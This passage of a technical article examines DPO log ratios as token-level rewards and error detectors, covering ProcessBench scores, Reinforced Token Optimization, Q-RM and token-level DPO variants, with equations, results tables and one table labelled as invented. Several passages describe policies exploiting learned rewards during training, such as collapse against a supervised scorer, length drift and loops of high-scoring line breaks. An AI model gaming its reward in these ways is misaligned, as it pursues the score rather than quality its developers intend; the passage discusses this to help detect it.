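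The better loss also accounts for only part of the improvement. Gao and colleagues update their scorer during reinforcement learning on the policy's new responses. Easy prompts produce mostly correct responses and hard prompts mostly incorrect ones. With plain updates on the smaller Llama model, the scorer's accuracy fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a scorer that never changed. Two corrections prevented this: one shifts the decision boundary according to how often the policy solves the prompt, and the other gives more weight to the rarer outcome. On the smallest Qwen model, with the extra candidate tokens in every run, accuracy was 14.7% with the older implicit scorer, 15.4% with the prefix-value loss and 16.7% after adding the two corrections, so the corrections contributed more than the new loss.

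A scorer with a good F1 score can still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. Q-RM almost matched the prefix-value model at finding errors on the smallest Qwen model, but a policy trained with Q-RM reached only 13.7%, although with a different algorithm, REINFORCE. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a policy could exploit a scorer trained on human step labels more easily than their own scorer, which uses no labels. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with the supervised scorer, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With their own scorer, the model finished training and reached 82.9% on MATH, compared with 80.1% with graded answers.

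### Log ratios beside other step verifiers

The F1 scores above compare only a few related methods. Gadetsky and colleagues provide two outside baselines, both using a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The first is a judge with no training for the task. It places a plus or minus sign after each step, measures the probability the language model assigns to that sign, and chooses the position of the first error that makes the signs most likely overall. The second is a scorer that learns from such probabilities, computed jointly for several solutions at a time. It uses neither step labels nor correct answers.

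| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8B | 52.2 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| Q-RM, 8B | 61.0 | 45.2 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 45.3 |
| Prefix-value model, 8B | 57.2 | 47.8 | 38.8 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Untrained judge, 14B | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Label-free scorer, 14B | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |

The DPO scorer does better than the untrained judge and worse than the label-free scorer on all four parts. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and generation. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that even the label-free scorer may lag behind the best supervised scorers on ProcessBench. The log ratio is therefore a usable detector in a model of this size, but not among the best.

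A scorer with an F1 near 42 makes many mistakes. If it were equally accurate on faulty and correct solutions, it would find the first error in about 42% of the faulty ones and wrongly report an error in about 58% of the correct ones.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the approach itself. ProcessBench marks steps that are wrong, while an advantage measures how a step changes the chance of a correct final answer. An error that the model usually corrects two lines later barely changes that chance, so even a perfect advantage estimate would miss it. The estimate would also flag a valid step that leads into a dead end, because that step lowers the chance a lot. Both results would lower its score on ProcessBench.

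### A test to run on one's own models

None of these comparisons includes plain surprisal as a baseline, although the scores in the job-offer example could come from surprisal alone. Another reason to include it is that, in best-of-N selection, Yuan and colleagues got more than half of their best scorer's gain from the reference model's own probabilities. A developer can run the following test with a trained model, its reference model and a few hundred prompts.

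1. Collect prompts whose answers someone can check, with one correct response to each.
2. In each response, pick a span that carries content, such as a number or a name, and write several replacements for it. Some should be wrong but likely, which one can find among the reference model's own top choices. Others should be right but unlikely, or should paraphrase the original. Include a few that are wrong and unlikely, like "250k", for comparison with the published example.
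3. Run both models on each version, and average the log ratios over the tokens of the span. Leave the text before the span unchanged, and ignore the scores after it.
4. Compute three baselines for the same spans: the average surprisal under the reference model, the position in the response, and a random number.
5. Take every pair of one wrong and one right span, and count how often the wrong one looks more suspicious. A tie counts as half. This share is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, and random choice gives 0.5. Decide before looking at the results that a low log ratio, a high surprisal and a late position count as suspicious.
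6. Report the share separately for pairs that set a likely error against an unlikely correct span. Surprisal will do badly on these pairs by design, so a score that tracks quality has to do better there.
7. Repeat the test with errors that the trained model made itself, since those may score high.

The next table shows the test applied to the offer and the job level in the Reddit summary. **All the numbers are invented**, and the log ratios use β = 0.1.

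| Span | Kind | Word number | Surprisal | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250k | wrong, unlikely | 11 | 3.5 | −0.15 |
| management | wrong, unlikely | 20 | 5.0 | −0.20 |
| 45k | wrong, likely | 11 | 0.8 | −0.01 |
| 41k | wrong, likely | 11 | 0.9 | +0.01 |
| 38k | right, original | 11 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| entry level | right, original | 20 | 0.4 | +0.02 |
| thirty-eight thousand | right, unlikely | 11 | 2.6 | −0.18 |
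| the bottom of that range | right, paraphrase | 11 | 3.0 | −0.08 |

Pairing each of the four wrong spans with each of the four right spans gives 16 pairs. By log ratio, "250k" looks more suspicious than three of the right spans, "management" more than all four, "45k" more than two and "41k" more than one, so the wrong span looks more suspicious in 10 of the 16 pairs.

| Rule | Pairs in the right order | AUC | Likely errors against unlikely correct spans |
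|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8 of 16 expected | 0.50 | 2 of 4 expected |
| Later position | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |
| Low log ratio | 10 of 16 | 0.63 | 0 of 4 |
| High surprisal | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0 of 4 |

In this invented case, the log ratio beats chance but not surprisal. A comparison with random choice alone would suggest that DPO had learned to find errors, even though the reference model does better without any preference training. On the four hardest pairs, both rules score the wrong number in ordinary words above the right number in unusual ones. Scoring by position gives exactly 0.5 because the replacements occupy the same places in the summary. Position could do better on solutions with naturally occurring errors, as could a scorer that simply gives later steps lower scores.

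The log ratio may add information even if it is worse than surprisal at finding errors. To check, one can compare each wrong span only with correct spans of nearly the same surprisal. If the log ratio still ranks clearly more than half of these pairs correctly, it contains information that the reference model's probabilities lack.

With eight spans, the gap between 0.63 and 0.75 is only two pairs and could easily be chance. With 200 prompts and one pair from each, each share would have a standard error of a little over 3 points, so a gap of 12 points would be hard to attribute to chance. When a prompt supplies several pairs, the errors in them are related, so the developer should resample whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty.

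## Using the log ratio as a dense reward in PPO

A developer who has a DPO model can give PPO a dense reward, meaning a log ratio at every token instead of one score at the end. The developer can calculate in advance which model this should produce, and with the most obvious coefficients it is the DPO model itself.

### What perfect training would produce

Let λ be the coefficient of PPO's divergence penalty, which need not equal the β from DPO training. PPO then maximises

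$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If λ = β, the two reference terms cancel, which leaves $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}})$. Its maximum is zero, reached only when $\pi=\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, so PPO would train the policy to reproduce a model the developer already has.

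For other values of λ, the formula for the best model under a divergence penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\kappa}\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\beta/\lambda$$

With κ below 1, the result lies between the reference model and the DPO model. With κ above 1, it goes past the DPO model in the same direction. In the two-token example, where the DPO model writes the rewarded response "aa" half the time, the probability of "aa" is $3^\kappa/(3^\kappa+3)$:

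| κ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "aa" | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

A large κ helps here because the DPO model's preferences are right, but it would magnify mistakes just as much. If the DPO model wrongly doubles the odds of one response over another, κ = 5 multiplies those odds by 32.

Without a penalty, κ is infinite and all the probability goes to the response with the highest summed log ratio. A token's reward can't exceed β times its surprisal under the reference model, so the highest totals tend to come from long text and text that is improbable under the reference model.

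If PPO doesn't discount, its objective depends on the rewards only through their sum over the response, so the optimum is the same whether each token gets its own score or the last token gets the total. Any improvement over the DPO model must therefore come from a κ other than 1, an added reward, training on the model's own fresh responses, or easier optimisation.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

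The best-known method of this kind is Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, designed to fix a mismatch in ordinary PPO. The divergence penalty applies at every token, but the learned reward arrives only at the end. RTO runs as follows:

1. Train a DPO model on the preference pairs, starting from a fine-tuned model.
2. Train a small explicit reward model on the same pairs.
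3. Copy the fine-tuned model to serve as the initial policy, and keep the original as the reference.
4. Draw prompts from the dataset and let the current policy write a response to each.
5. Run the DPO model and the reference model over these responses to get a reward for every token.
6. Update the policy with PPO, then return to step 4.

For token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, let $R^{\text{DPO}}_t$ be the logarithm of the DPO model's probability for the token divided by the reference model's, without the factor β. Let $R^{\pi}_t$ be the same quantity with the current policy π in place of the DPO model. The reward is

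$$r_t=\beta_1 R^{\text{DPO}}_t-\beta_2 R^{\pi}_t+\mathbf 1[t=T]\,\beta_3\,r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{MLE}}$ is the explicit model's score for the whole response. In the main experiments, β₁ is 0.05, β₂ is 0.01 and β₃ is 1. Zhong and colleagues advise a small β₁ so that the DPO scores don't dominate.

These coefficients give κ = 5. Ignoring the software's reward normalisation, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-4}\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}^{5}\,e^{100\,r_{\text{MLE}}}$. RTO's optimum therefore lies well past the DPO model, and it also depends on a second reward that was not used to train the DPO model.

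Zhong and colleagues include the whole-response reward because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses. The average sign of the log ratio suggests why the dense term alone could cause both. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the average token score is negative and shorter responses receive a smaller total penalty. Once the policy resembles the DPO model, the average reward per token is $(\beta_1-\beta_2)$ times the divergence of the DPO model from the reference. With a divergence of 0.05 per token, the total reward averages 0.2 for a 100-token response and 1.0 for a 500-token response, regardless of content.

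### The sample-efficiency theorem

Zhong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a theoretical version of RTO. It assumes that the true reward of a token is linear, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$, where φ is a known list of $d$ features and θ* an unknown list of weights, both of bounded size. It also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences over summed rewards. The algorithm fits the weights to the pairs, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each token's reward, and finds the exact best model for the result. With high probability, the gap between this model $\hat\pi$ and the true optimum is at most

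$$2\varrho\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^*}\Big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $d^*$ describes the text that the optimal model writes. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is large for tokens whose features the preference pairs hardly cover. If coverage is good, the first term shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

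The factor ϱ grows like √d in the theorem, but its full definition in the appendix also contains a factor of roughly $e^{HLB}$, where $H$ is the maximum response length and $LB$ bounds the reward of one token. For 1,000 tokens and a bound of 0.01, this exponential factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it would take about 485 million times as many pairs.

The coverage condition is also demanding because the matrix Σ is built from differences between the feature totals of two whole responses. If the features can express a redistribution of credit among tokens, adding more pairs never covers that redistribution, and the first term stops shrinking. A variant in the appendix largely avoids this problem by averaging the features over the text before measuring coverage.

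The theorem doesn't cover the practical method, which has no linear features and makes no allowance for uncertainty. A second result concerns exploration by a learner that tries responses and sees a true reward for each token, equal to the token's log-probability under an expert model. If the vocabulary has two tokens, responses are three tokens long and the best response has probability at least ½, the learner needs at most four tries to find the best response, compared with eight if it sees only the total reward for each response. This supports dense rewards in general, but it assumes that the per-token rewards are correct.

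### Results and ablations

Zhong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used the UltraFeedback pairs. The ordinary PPO run used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO's explicit reward model had only 1 billion. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. On both benchmarks, a language model judges the answers, and a second score corrects for length or style.

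Three further runs changed how RTO assigns rewards to tokens. Semi-RTO gives each sentence's total at the end of the sentence, and DDPO gives the whole total at the last token. RS-PPO gives the DPO scores token by token, then subtracts their sum from the last token's reward. The example answer from the beginning shows the difference, assuming β₁ = 0.05, an invented whole-response reward of 1, and a policy that still equals the reference, so the penalty is zero.

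| Token | Ordinary PPO | RTO | DDPO | RS-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | −0.011 | 0 | −0.011 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| . | 1 | 1 | 1.024 | 0.976 |
| Total | 1 | 1.024 | 1.024 | 1 |

RTO and DDPO have the same total, and so the same optimum. RS-PPO has the same total as PPO with the explicit reward alone, because its dense scores are potential-based shaping with a potential that returns to zero at the end. (PRIME leaves out this final subtraction, so its dense scores do change the optimum.)

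The results are win rates in percent:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 13.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 12.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model | 25.5 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Semi-RTO | 23.8 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
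| DDPO | 21.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| RS-PPO | 27.5 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on style-controlled Arena-Hard. Its lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 is only 1.5 points, and the paper gives no standard errors for these scores.

The ablations are more informative than the main comparison. DDPO had the same total reward as RTO but scored 6 to 9 points lower, so most of the benefit comes from receiving the reward early. RS-PPO nearly matched RTO even though the DPO model does not affect its optimal policy. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO scores help mainly as shaping, and the results support this. The log ratio helped the policy learn faster to produce responses that the explicit reward model scored highly, which is a much weaker property than measuring the quality of each token.

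No run used a different potential, such as one based on surprisal, so the experiment can't show that the DPO scores work better than other signals would. Adding dense rewards (from DDPO to RTO) raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 9.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 5.9, which suggests that longer answers contributed to the gain.

Zhong and colleagues also trained RTO and PPO on fractions of the dataset. RTO matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data, while PPO levelled off early.

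A smaller test used Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries, with β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.05, so κ was 2. The listed settings include no whole-response reward. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summary to DPO's in 61 of 100 comparisons, about two standard errors above chance. RTO and DDPO both maximised the implicit reward, but after one epoch its average was about 0.4 with RTO and −0.2 with DDPO, which is direct evidence that optimisation was easier with RTO. RTO's 67% win rate over PPO means less, because the PPO model lost to the fine-tuned model it started from in 59% of comparisons.

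### Line breaks with high scores

The main criticism of DPO scores as rewards comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They took a right and a wrong answer to a problem from GSM8K, a school maths dataset, and coloured the tokens by score. The DPO scores were high on line breaks in both answers, but not on the tokens that decided the result, such as "$7" and "$133". The paper shows more examples in an appendix but doesn't count how often this happens across a dataset. Line breaks are the only punctuation-like tokens it names, so it doesn't establish a bias towards punctuation in general.

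Chen and colleagues blame a conflict between generating text and scoring it. A badly trained model can be confident about a wrong answer, and the high probability it gives a token then becomes a high reward. They also say that the reference model introduces uncertainty and can cause outliers.

The first complaint applies more to plain probabilities than to ratios, since a wrong token that is likely under both models scores near zero. It does apply to ratios where DPO raised the probability of a wrong token. The conflict between generation and scoring also doesn't show in whole-response accuracy. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the DPO scorer ranked 84.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.2% for the method that Chen and colleagues propose instead, and it was also ahead on the other three parts. If generation does interfere with scoring, the harm must be in how the score is spread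 over the tokens.

### A separate scorer

Their alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), is a language model that reads the text up to and including a token and outputs a number $Z$ for it. It generates no text and needs no reference model. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the average score over each response:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar Z_w-\bar Z_l)-c\big)$$

with β = 0.2 and the offset $c$ = 2. Chen and colleagues derive this from the soft Bellman equations in two approximate steps. They assume that the optimal scorer is almost certain about the best token in every state, which removes a sum over the vocabulary. They then replace a remaining term, which varies from pair to pair, with the constant $c$.

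According to the Q-RM analysis, $Z$ differs from the optimal Q-function by an amount that depends only on the state. Like a baseline, this amount wouldn't bias the policy's updates, though it adds noise. But the loss constrains only the average of $Z$ over each response, so preferences between whole responses don't determine how Q-RM divides credit among tokens, just as they don't for DPO. In practice, Q-RM is an explicit reward model that averages its outputs over the tokens, and any advantage it has comes from how such a network generalises.

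The software standardises the $Z$ scores over the batch to mean 0 and variance 1. In REINFORCE, each token's update uses only that token's standardised $Z$. In PPO, the advantage is the standardised $Z$ minus the divergence penalty and a value model's prediction. Neither algorithm adds the scores of later tokens, because a Q-value already includes future rewards.

Chen and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter scorers on about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K and 95,000 for MATH. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

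| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 63.1 | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| DPO on the policy itself | 68.2 | 29.8 | 49.0 |
| PPO, whole-response reward | 66.3 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO, DPO scores | 68.7 | 27.4 | 48.0 |
| PPO, Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 | 52.6 |
| REINFORCE, whole-response reward | 67.6 | 29.6 | 48.6 |
| REINFORCE, DPO scores | 68.5 | 26.6 | 47.6 |
| REINFORCE, Q-RM | 72.1 | 34.5 | 53.3 |

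Q-RM beat the other two rewards by 4 to 6 points on average. The DPO scores did slightly better than a whole-response reward in PPO and slightly worse in REINFORCE, and on MATH they left the policy just below its starting point. Running DPO directly on the small policy gave a better average than either.

The results on other tasks are less clear. On answering questions about a passage, PPO averaged 0.563 with the DPO scores and 0.596 with Q-RM, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07. On AlpacaEval 2, REINFORCE with Q-RM had the best length-controlled win rate, at 27.1%, but in PPO another token-level scorer did better than Q-RM, at 26.5% to 26.1%. That scorer also averages its outputs, after passing them through a squashing function.

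Chen and colleagues report that PPO with Q-RM reached the accuracy of PPO with a whole-response reward on GSM8K using about a twelfth of the samples. The PPO settings probably exaggerate this gap, because their discount factor of 0.9 shrinks a reward at the end of the response to about 0.5% of its size for a token 50 places earlier. The whole-response reward therefore gave almost no training signal to most tokens in a long solution, while Q-RM bypasses discounting. Q-RM's lead with REINFORCE, whose settings list no discount, is better evidence for the method.

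The settings may also explain why the DPO scores did so much worse here than in RTO. The standardisation applied to all rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and raw log ratios with a standard deviation of 1, κ would be about 100, compared with 5 in RTO. Subtracting the batch average from every token's score causes a further distortion when PPO adds the scores up, because it adds or removes a fixed amount of reward per token. The DPO runs also lacked RTO's whole-response reward, so these results are evidence against one way of using the scores, but they don't test RTO.

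### Later comparisons

The GRPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, which found no dependable gain from DPO scores, didn't include RTO either.

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) compares token-level and whole-response DPO rewards for training a smaller student model with PPO. The reward comes from a large DPO model and its reference model, while the penalty keeps the student near its own fine-tuned starting model. Because the two references differ, they don't cancel, so even with equal coefficients the optimum is the student's starting model reweighted by the large models' ratio, not the DPO model.

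Most of the recent evidence on κ comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student writes responses and a teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at every token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is reinforcement learning with the log ratio of teacher to reference as the reward and κ fixed at 1. In its experiments, values of κ between 0 and 1 gave students whose accuracy and response length lay between those of the reference and the teacher. With κ above 1, a single student outperformed several specialised teachers in maths and programming. This is the clearest sign that going beyond the model behind the ratio can improve results. But those teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, so the ratio reflected something other than preferences between whole responses.

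*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the best κ varied. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, maths accuracy peaked at 47.5% with κ = 1.25, up from 46.3% at κ = 1. Code accuracy was 62.6% at κ = 1, 61.7% at 1.25 and 63.6% at 1.5, and this fall and rise suggests that part of the variation is noise. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses κ = 1.25 as a baseline and gives each token only its own term, with no share of later rewards. The optimum is then a mixture of the two models' next-token probabilities, rescaled at each position. It differs from the whole-response optimum unless κ is 1.

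### How failure shows in training

The first sign of over-optimization is a dense reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. This happened to the DPO models that Liu and colleagues trained to write database queries without reasoning, and PPO optimizes the same quantity directly. A rising dense reward is therefore not evidence of progress. A developer needs to measure quality on held-out prompts, using a separate judge or checkable answers, and should log the dense reward, the whole-response reward and the penalty separately.

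The second sign is a drift in length, which at its extreme becomes a loop of one high-scoring token. As an invented example, suppose that after a line break the reference model writes another one with probability 0.5 and the DPO model does so with probability 0.8. In units of the penalty coefficient, each repetition earns a reward of κ log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47κ, and making the repetition certain adds a KL penalty of log(1/0.5), or 0.69. At κ = 1 the policy loses 0.22 on each repetition, so long runs stay rare. Above a κ of about 1.5 the policy gains from each repetition (0.25 at κ = 2), and the best policy fills the response with line breaks up to the length limit. A token that is harmless in the DPO model can therefore cause a loop in a model trained on its scores.

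Sun and colleagues describe a related failure in distillation, where a few extreme log ratios dominate the updates and training becomes unstable. Their remedy splits the reward for each token into two parts:

$$\kappa\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi}+(\kappa-1)\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The first part pulls the student towards the teacher, and the method leaves it unchanged. The second part pushes the student beyond the teacher, and the method shrinks it wherever the two disagree strongly, keeping the effective κ between 1 and 2. This gave 47.7% in maths and 63.5% in code, about as good as the best fixed κ for each, without having to search for that value.

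To catch such problems early, a developer can track the average response length, the share of responses that hit the length limit, and the share of the dense reward that comes from the top 1% of tokens. Printing those tokens also helps, because if most of them are line breaks or stock openings, the policy is learning a format.

RS-PPO removes the incentive for loops by subtracting, at the last token, any reward that a run of line breaks has accumulated. The code must make the same subtraction for responses that the length limit cuts off, since those are the most likely to contain a loop.

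## Rewriting the preference loss at the token level

A common complaint about DPO is that its loss adds up the token log ratios without weights, as if every token mattered equally. But when Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO one token at a time, the state values cancel and the unweighted loss comes out exactly. A loss that treats tokens differently therefore has to change one of the derivation's assumptions. Each of these methods changes a different one:

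- DPO uses the same β at every token. *Se-DPO* lets β vary by position.
- DPO counts the future rewards that the best model would earn. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, count those that the reference model would earn.
- DPO applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole responses. *TokenRatio* applies it to pairs of next tokens.
- DPO has labels only for whole responses. Li and colleagues add scores for segments.

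### When β varies by position

Suppose the penalty coefficient depends on the text so far, so that the model can move further from the reference in some places than in others. The soft Bellman equations still hold, with β(s) in place of β:

$$\beta(s_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

If each log ratio is multiplied by the coefficient at its own position, the values still cancel along the response, so the DPO loss with those weights is exact.

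Any other weights leave something behind. Suppose the penalty is β everywhere, but the loss multiplies token $t$'s score by $c_t$. Then the sum over a response is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\,\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\,r(s_t,a_t)-c_0V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(c_{t-1}-c_t)\,V^*(s_t)$$

Wherever the weight changes from one token to the next, part of a state value is left over. The two responses pass through different states once their wording differs, so these leftover terms don't cancel in the loss.

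The two-token example shows the size of the error. As before, only "aa" earns a reward (1.099), and the reference model picks each token with probability 0.5. Here β is 1 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. The best model writes the first "a" with probability 0.691 and the second "a" with probability 0.9. The table gives the weighted sums of its log ratios, with the weights for the first and second token at the top.

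| Response | True reward | Weights 1 and 0.5 | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.099 | 0.617 | 0.911 | 1.499 |
| ab | 0 | −0.481 | −1.286 | −2.895 |
| ba | 0 | −0.481 | −0.481 | −0.481 |

With weights of 1 and 0.5, which match the penalty, "ab" and "ba" get equal sums and "aa" gets a sum 1.099 higher, as with the true rewards. With equal weights, the sums imply that people would prefer "ba" to "ab" 69% of the time, and weights of 1 and 2 raise this to 92%.

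*Se-DPO* uses weights of the last kind. Its formula for a token's reward multiplies the log ratio by $\beta_t$, the coefficient at that position, but its loss multiplies the score by $\beta/\beta_t$ when the factor should be $\beta_t/\beta$. *Se-DPO* describes the loss as a principled approximation in a footnote about the uncancelled normalisers.

The normalisers in that footnote do not cancel even when β is constant, because the derivation chooses each token for its immediate reward and leaves out the value of the next state. In the example with β = 1 throughout, neither first token has a reward of its own, so each keeps probability one half. The log ratios then sum to −0.693 for "ab" and 0 for "ba". These sums differ because the log of the normaliser is ln 2 after "a" and zero after "b".

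The exact loss also gives the largest weights to the positions with the strictest penalty, where the model should move least. People who design token weights usually want the reverse, with important tokens moving most. Doubling a weight halves the log ratio that a given advantage produces at the optimum, but it also doubles the gradient on the token during training. With one label per pair, training never reaches an optimum, so the larger gradient may well determine how far the token moves.

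For the rewriting to be exact, each token's weight must also depend only on the text before that token. Weights that depend on the token itself, or that a developer rescales over the whole response, don't correspond to any penalty of this form. Most methods that estimate weights, whether from other models or from the model's own signals, produce weights of these kinds.

### Token-level DPO

Zeng and colleagues wanted to control how far training moves the model from its reference. In a DPO run on film reviews, they found that the model drifted faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. They measured the drift with the *sequential KL divergence*, which adds up the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after every prefix of a response:

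$$D(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

This is a *forward* divergence because the reference model comes first. DPO's own penalty is a *reverse* divergence, with the trained model first. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that a sum like this equals the divergence between whole responses only when the prefixes are sampled from the model named first. Here the prefixes come from the preference data, so $D(y)$ measures drift along one particular response.

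The method starts from a new objective. After each prefix in the data, the model should choose next-token probabilities that maximise the reference model's advantage minus β times the reverse divergence. The solution gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

The normaliser $Z(s)$ differs between the two responses. However, it is the same for every token that could follow a given prefix, so subtracting the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's choices removes it:

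$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The advantages of any policy add up to the response's reward minus the value of the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives a loss with two terms, the usual gap in implicit rewards and a gap in divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\beta\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]\Big)$$

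The divergence term recentres the scores, so that their average over the reference model's tokens is exactly zero.

This also removes the mismatch between "ab" and "ba" that arose in the two-token example when the reference model finished the text. With the divergences added, both sum to −0.275, so the loss is exact for its own objective. But that objective is only to improve on the reference model one token at a time. The resulting model writes "aa" 47.5% of the time instead of 50%, and reaches 0.403 on DPO's penalised objective, whose maximum is 0.405. The shortfall is tiny here but could grow in longer text.

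Training can also lower this loss by increasing the divergence along the preferred response, which Zeng and colleagues didn't want. Their second version, TDPO₂, prevents this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\alpha\beta\big[D(y_l)-\text{sg}(D(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg keeps the value of $D(y_w)$ in the loss but blocks its gradient. The coefficient α is 0.5 by default because larger values made the reward hard to raise.

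With these two changes, the loss no longer follows from the derivation. It is ordinary DPO plus a penalty for diverging from the reference model along rejected responses, and the penalty is uneven across tokens. Suppose training makes a rejected token 100 times less likely while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The divergence at that position is 3.9 if the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.04 if it gave it 0.01. The penalty therefore mostly limits how far training lowers the probability of predictable tokens, which a good answer would often share.

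On the film reviews, both versions reached higher rewards than DPO at the same divergence. The next experiment trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured accuracy against the preferred test responses and the entropy of 25 sampled responses (higher means more varied).

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a forward divergence penalty | 54.7 | 4.71 |
| DPO | 59.4 | 3.20 |
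| TDPO₁ | 60.1 | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3 | 4.92 |

TDPO₁, the version that follows from the theory, made the output more varied but hardly more accurate. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from TDPO₂, the version with the stop-gradient and α. GPT-4 also judged TDPO₂'s answers better than those of the other methods on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

Later work has reused parts of the method. *CHiP* (2025), which trains models that also process images, keeps only the sequential divergence as its token-level term and compares whole responses and segments separately. *TGDPO* (2025) also replaces the whole-response objective with a series of one-token problems, which give an upper bound on that objective, and adds existing token rewards.

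### A preference model for next tokens

*TokenRatio*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, objects that methods such as Token-level DPO still compare whole responses and merely redistribute the result. Its method, TBPO, assumes that a preference exists at every position between the winner's next token and the loser's, each after its own prefix:

$$P(y^w_t\succ y^l_t\mid s^w_t,s^l_t)=\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y^w_t)-S(s^l_t,y^l_t)\big)$$

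The score $S$ is the reference model's Q-function in the variant TBPO-Q and its advantage in TBPO-A. In practice, nobody makes token-level judgements, and the data still contain one label per pair of responses.

With $\ell_t$ as the score of token $t$ (β included), the model's margin at position $t$ is

$$m_t=\ell^w_t-\ell^l_t-\beta\log w_t$$

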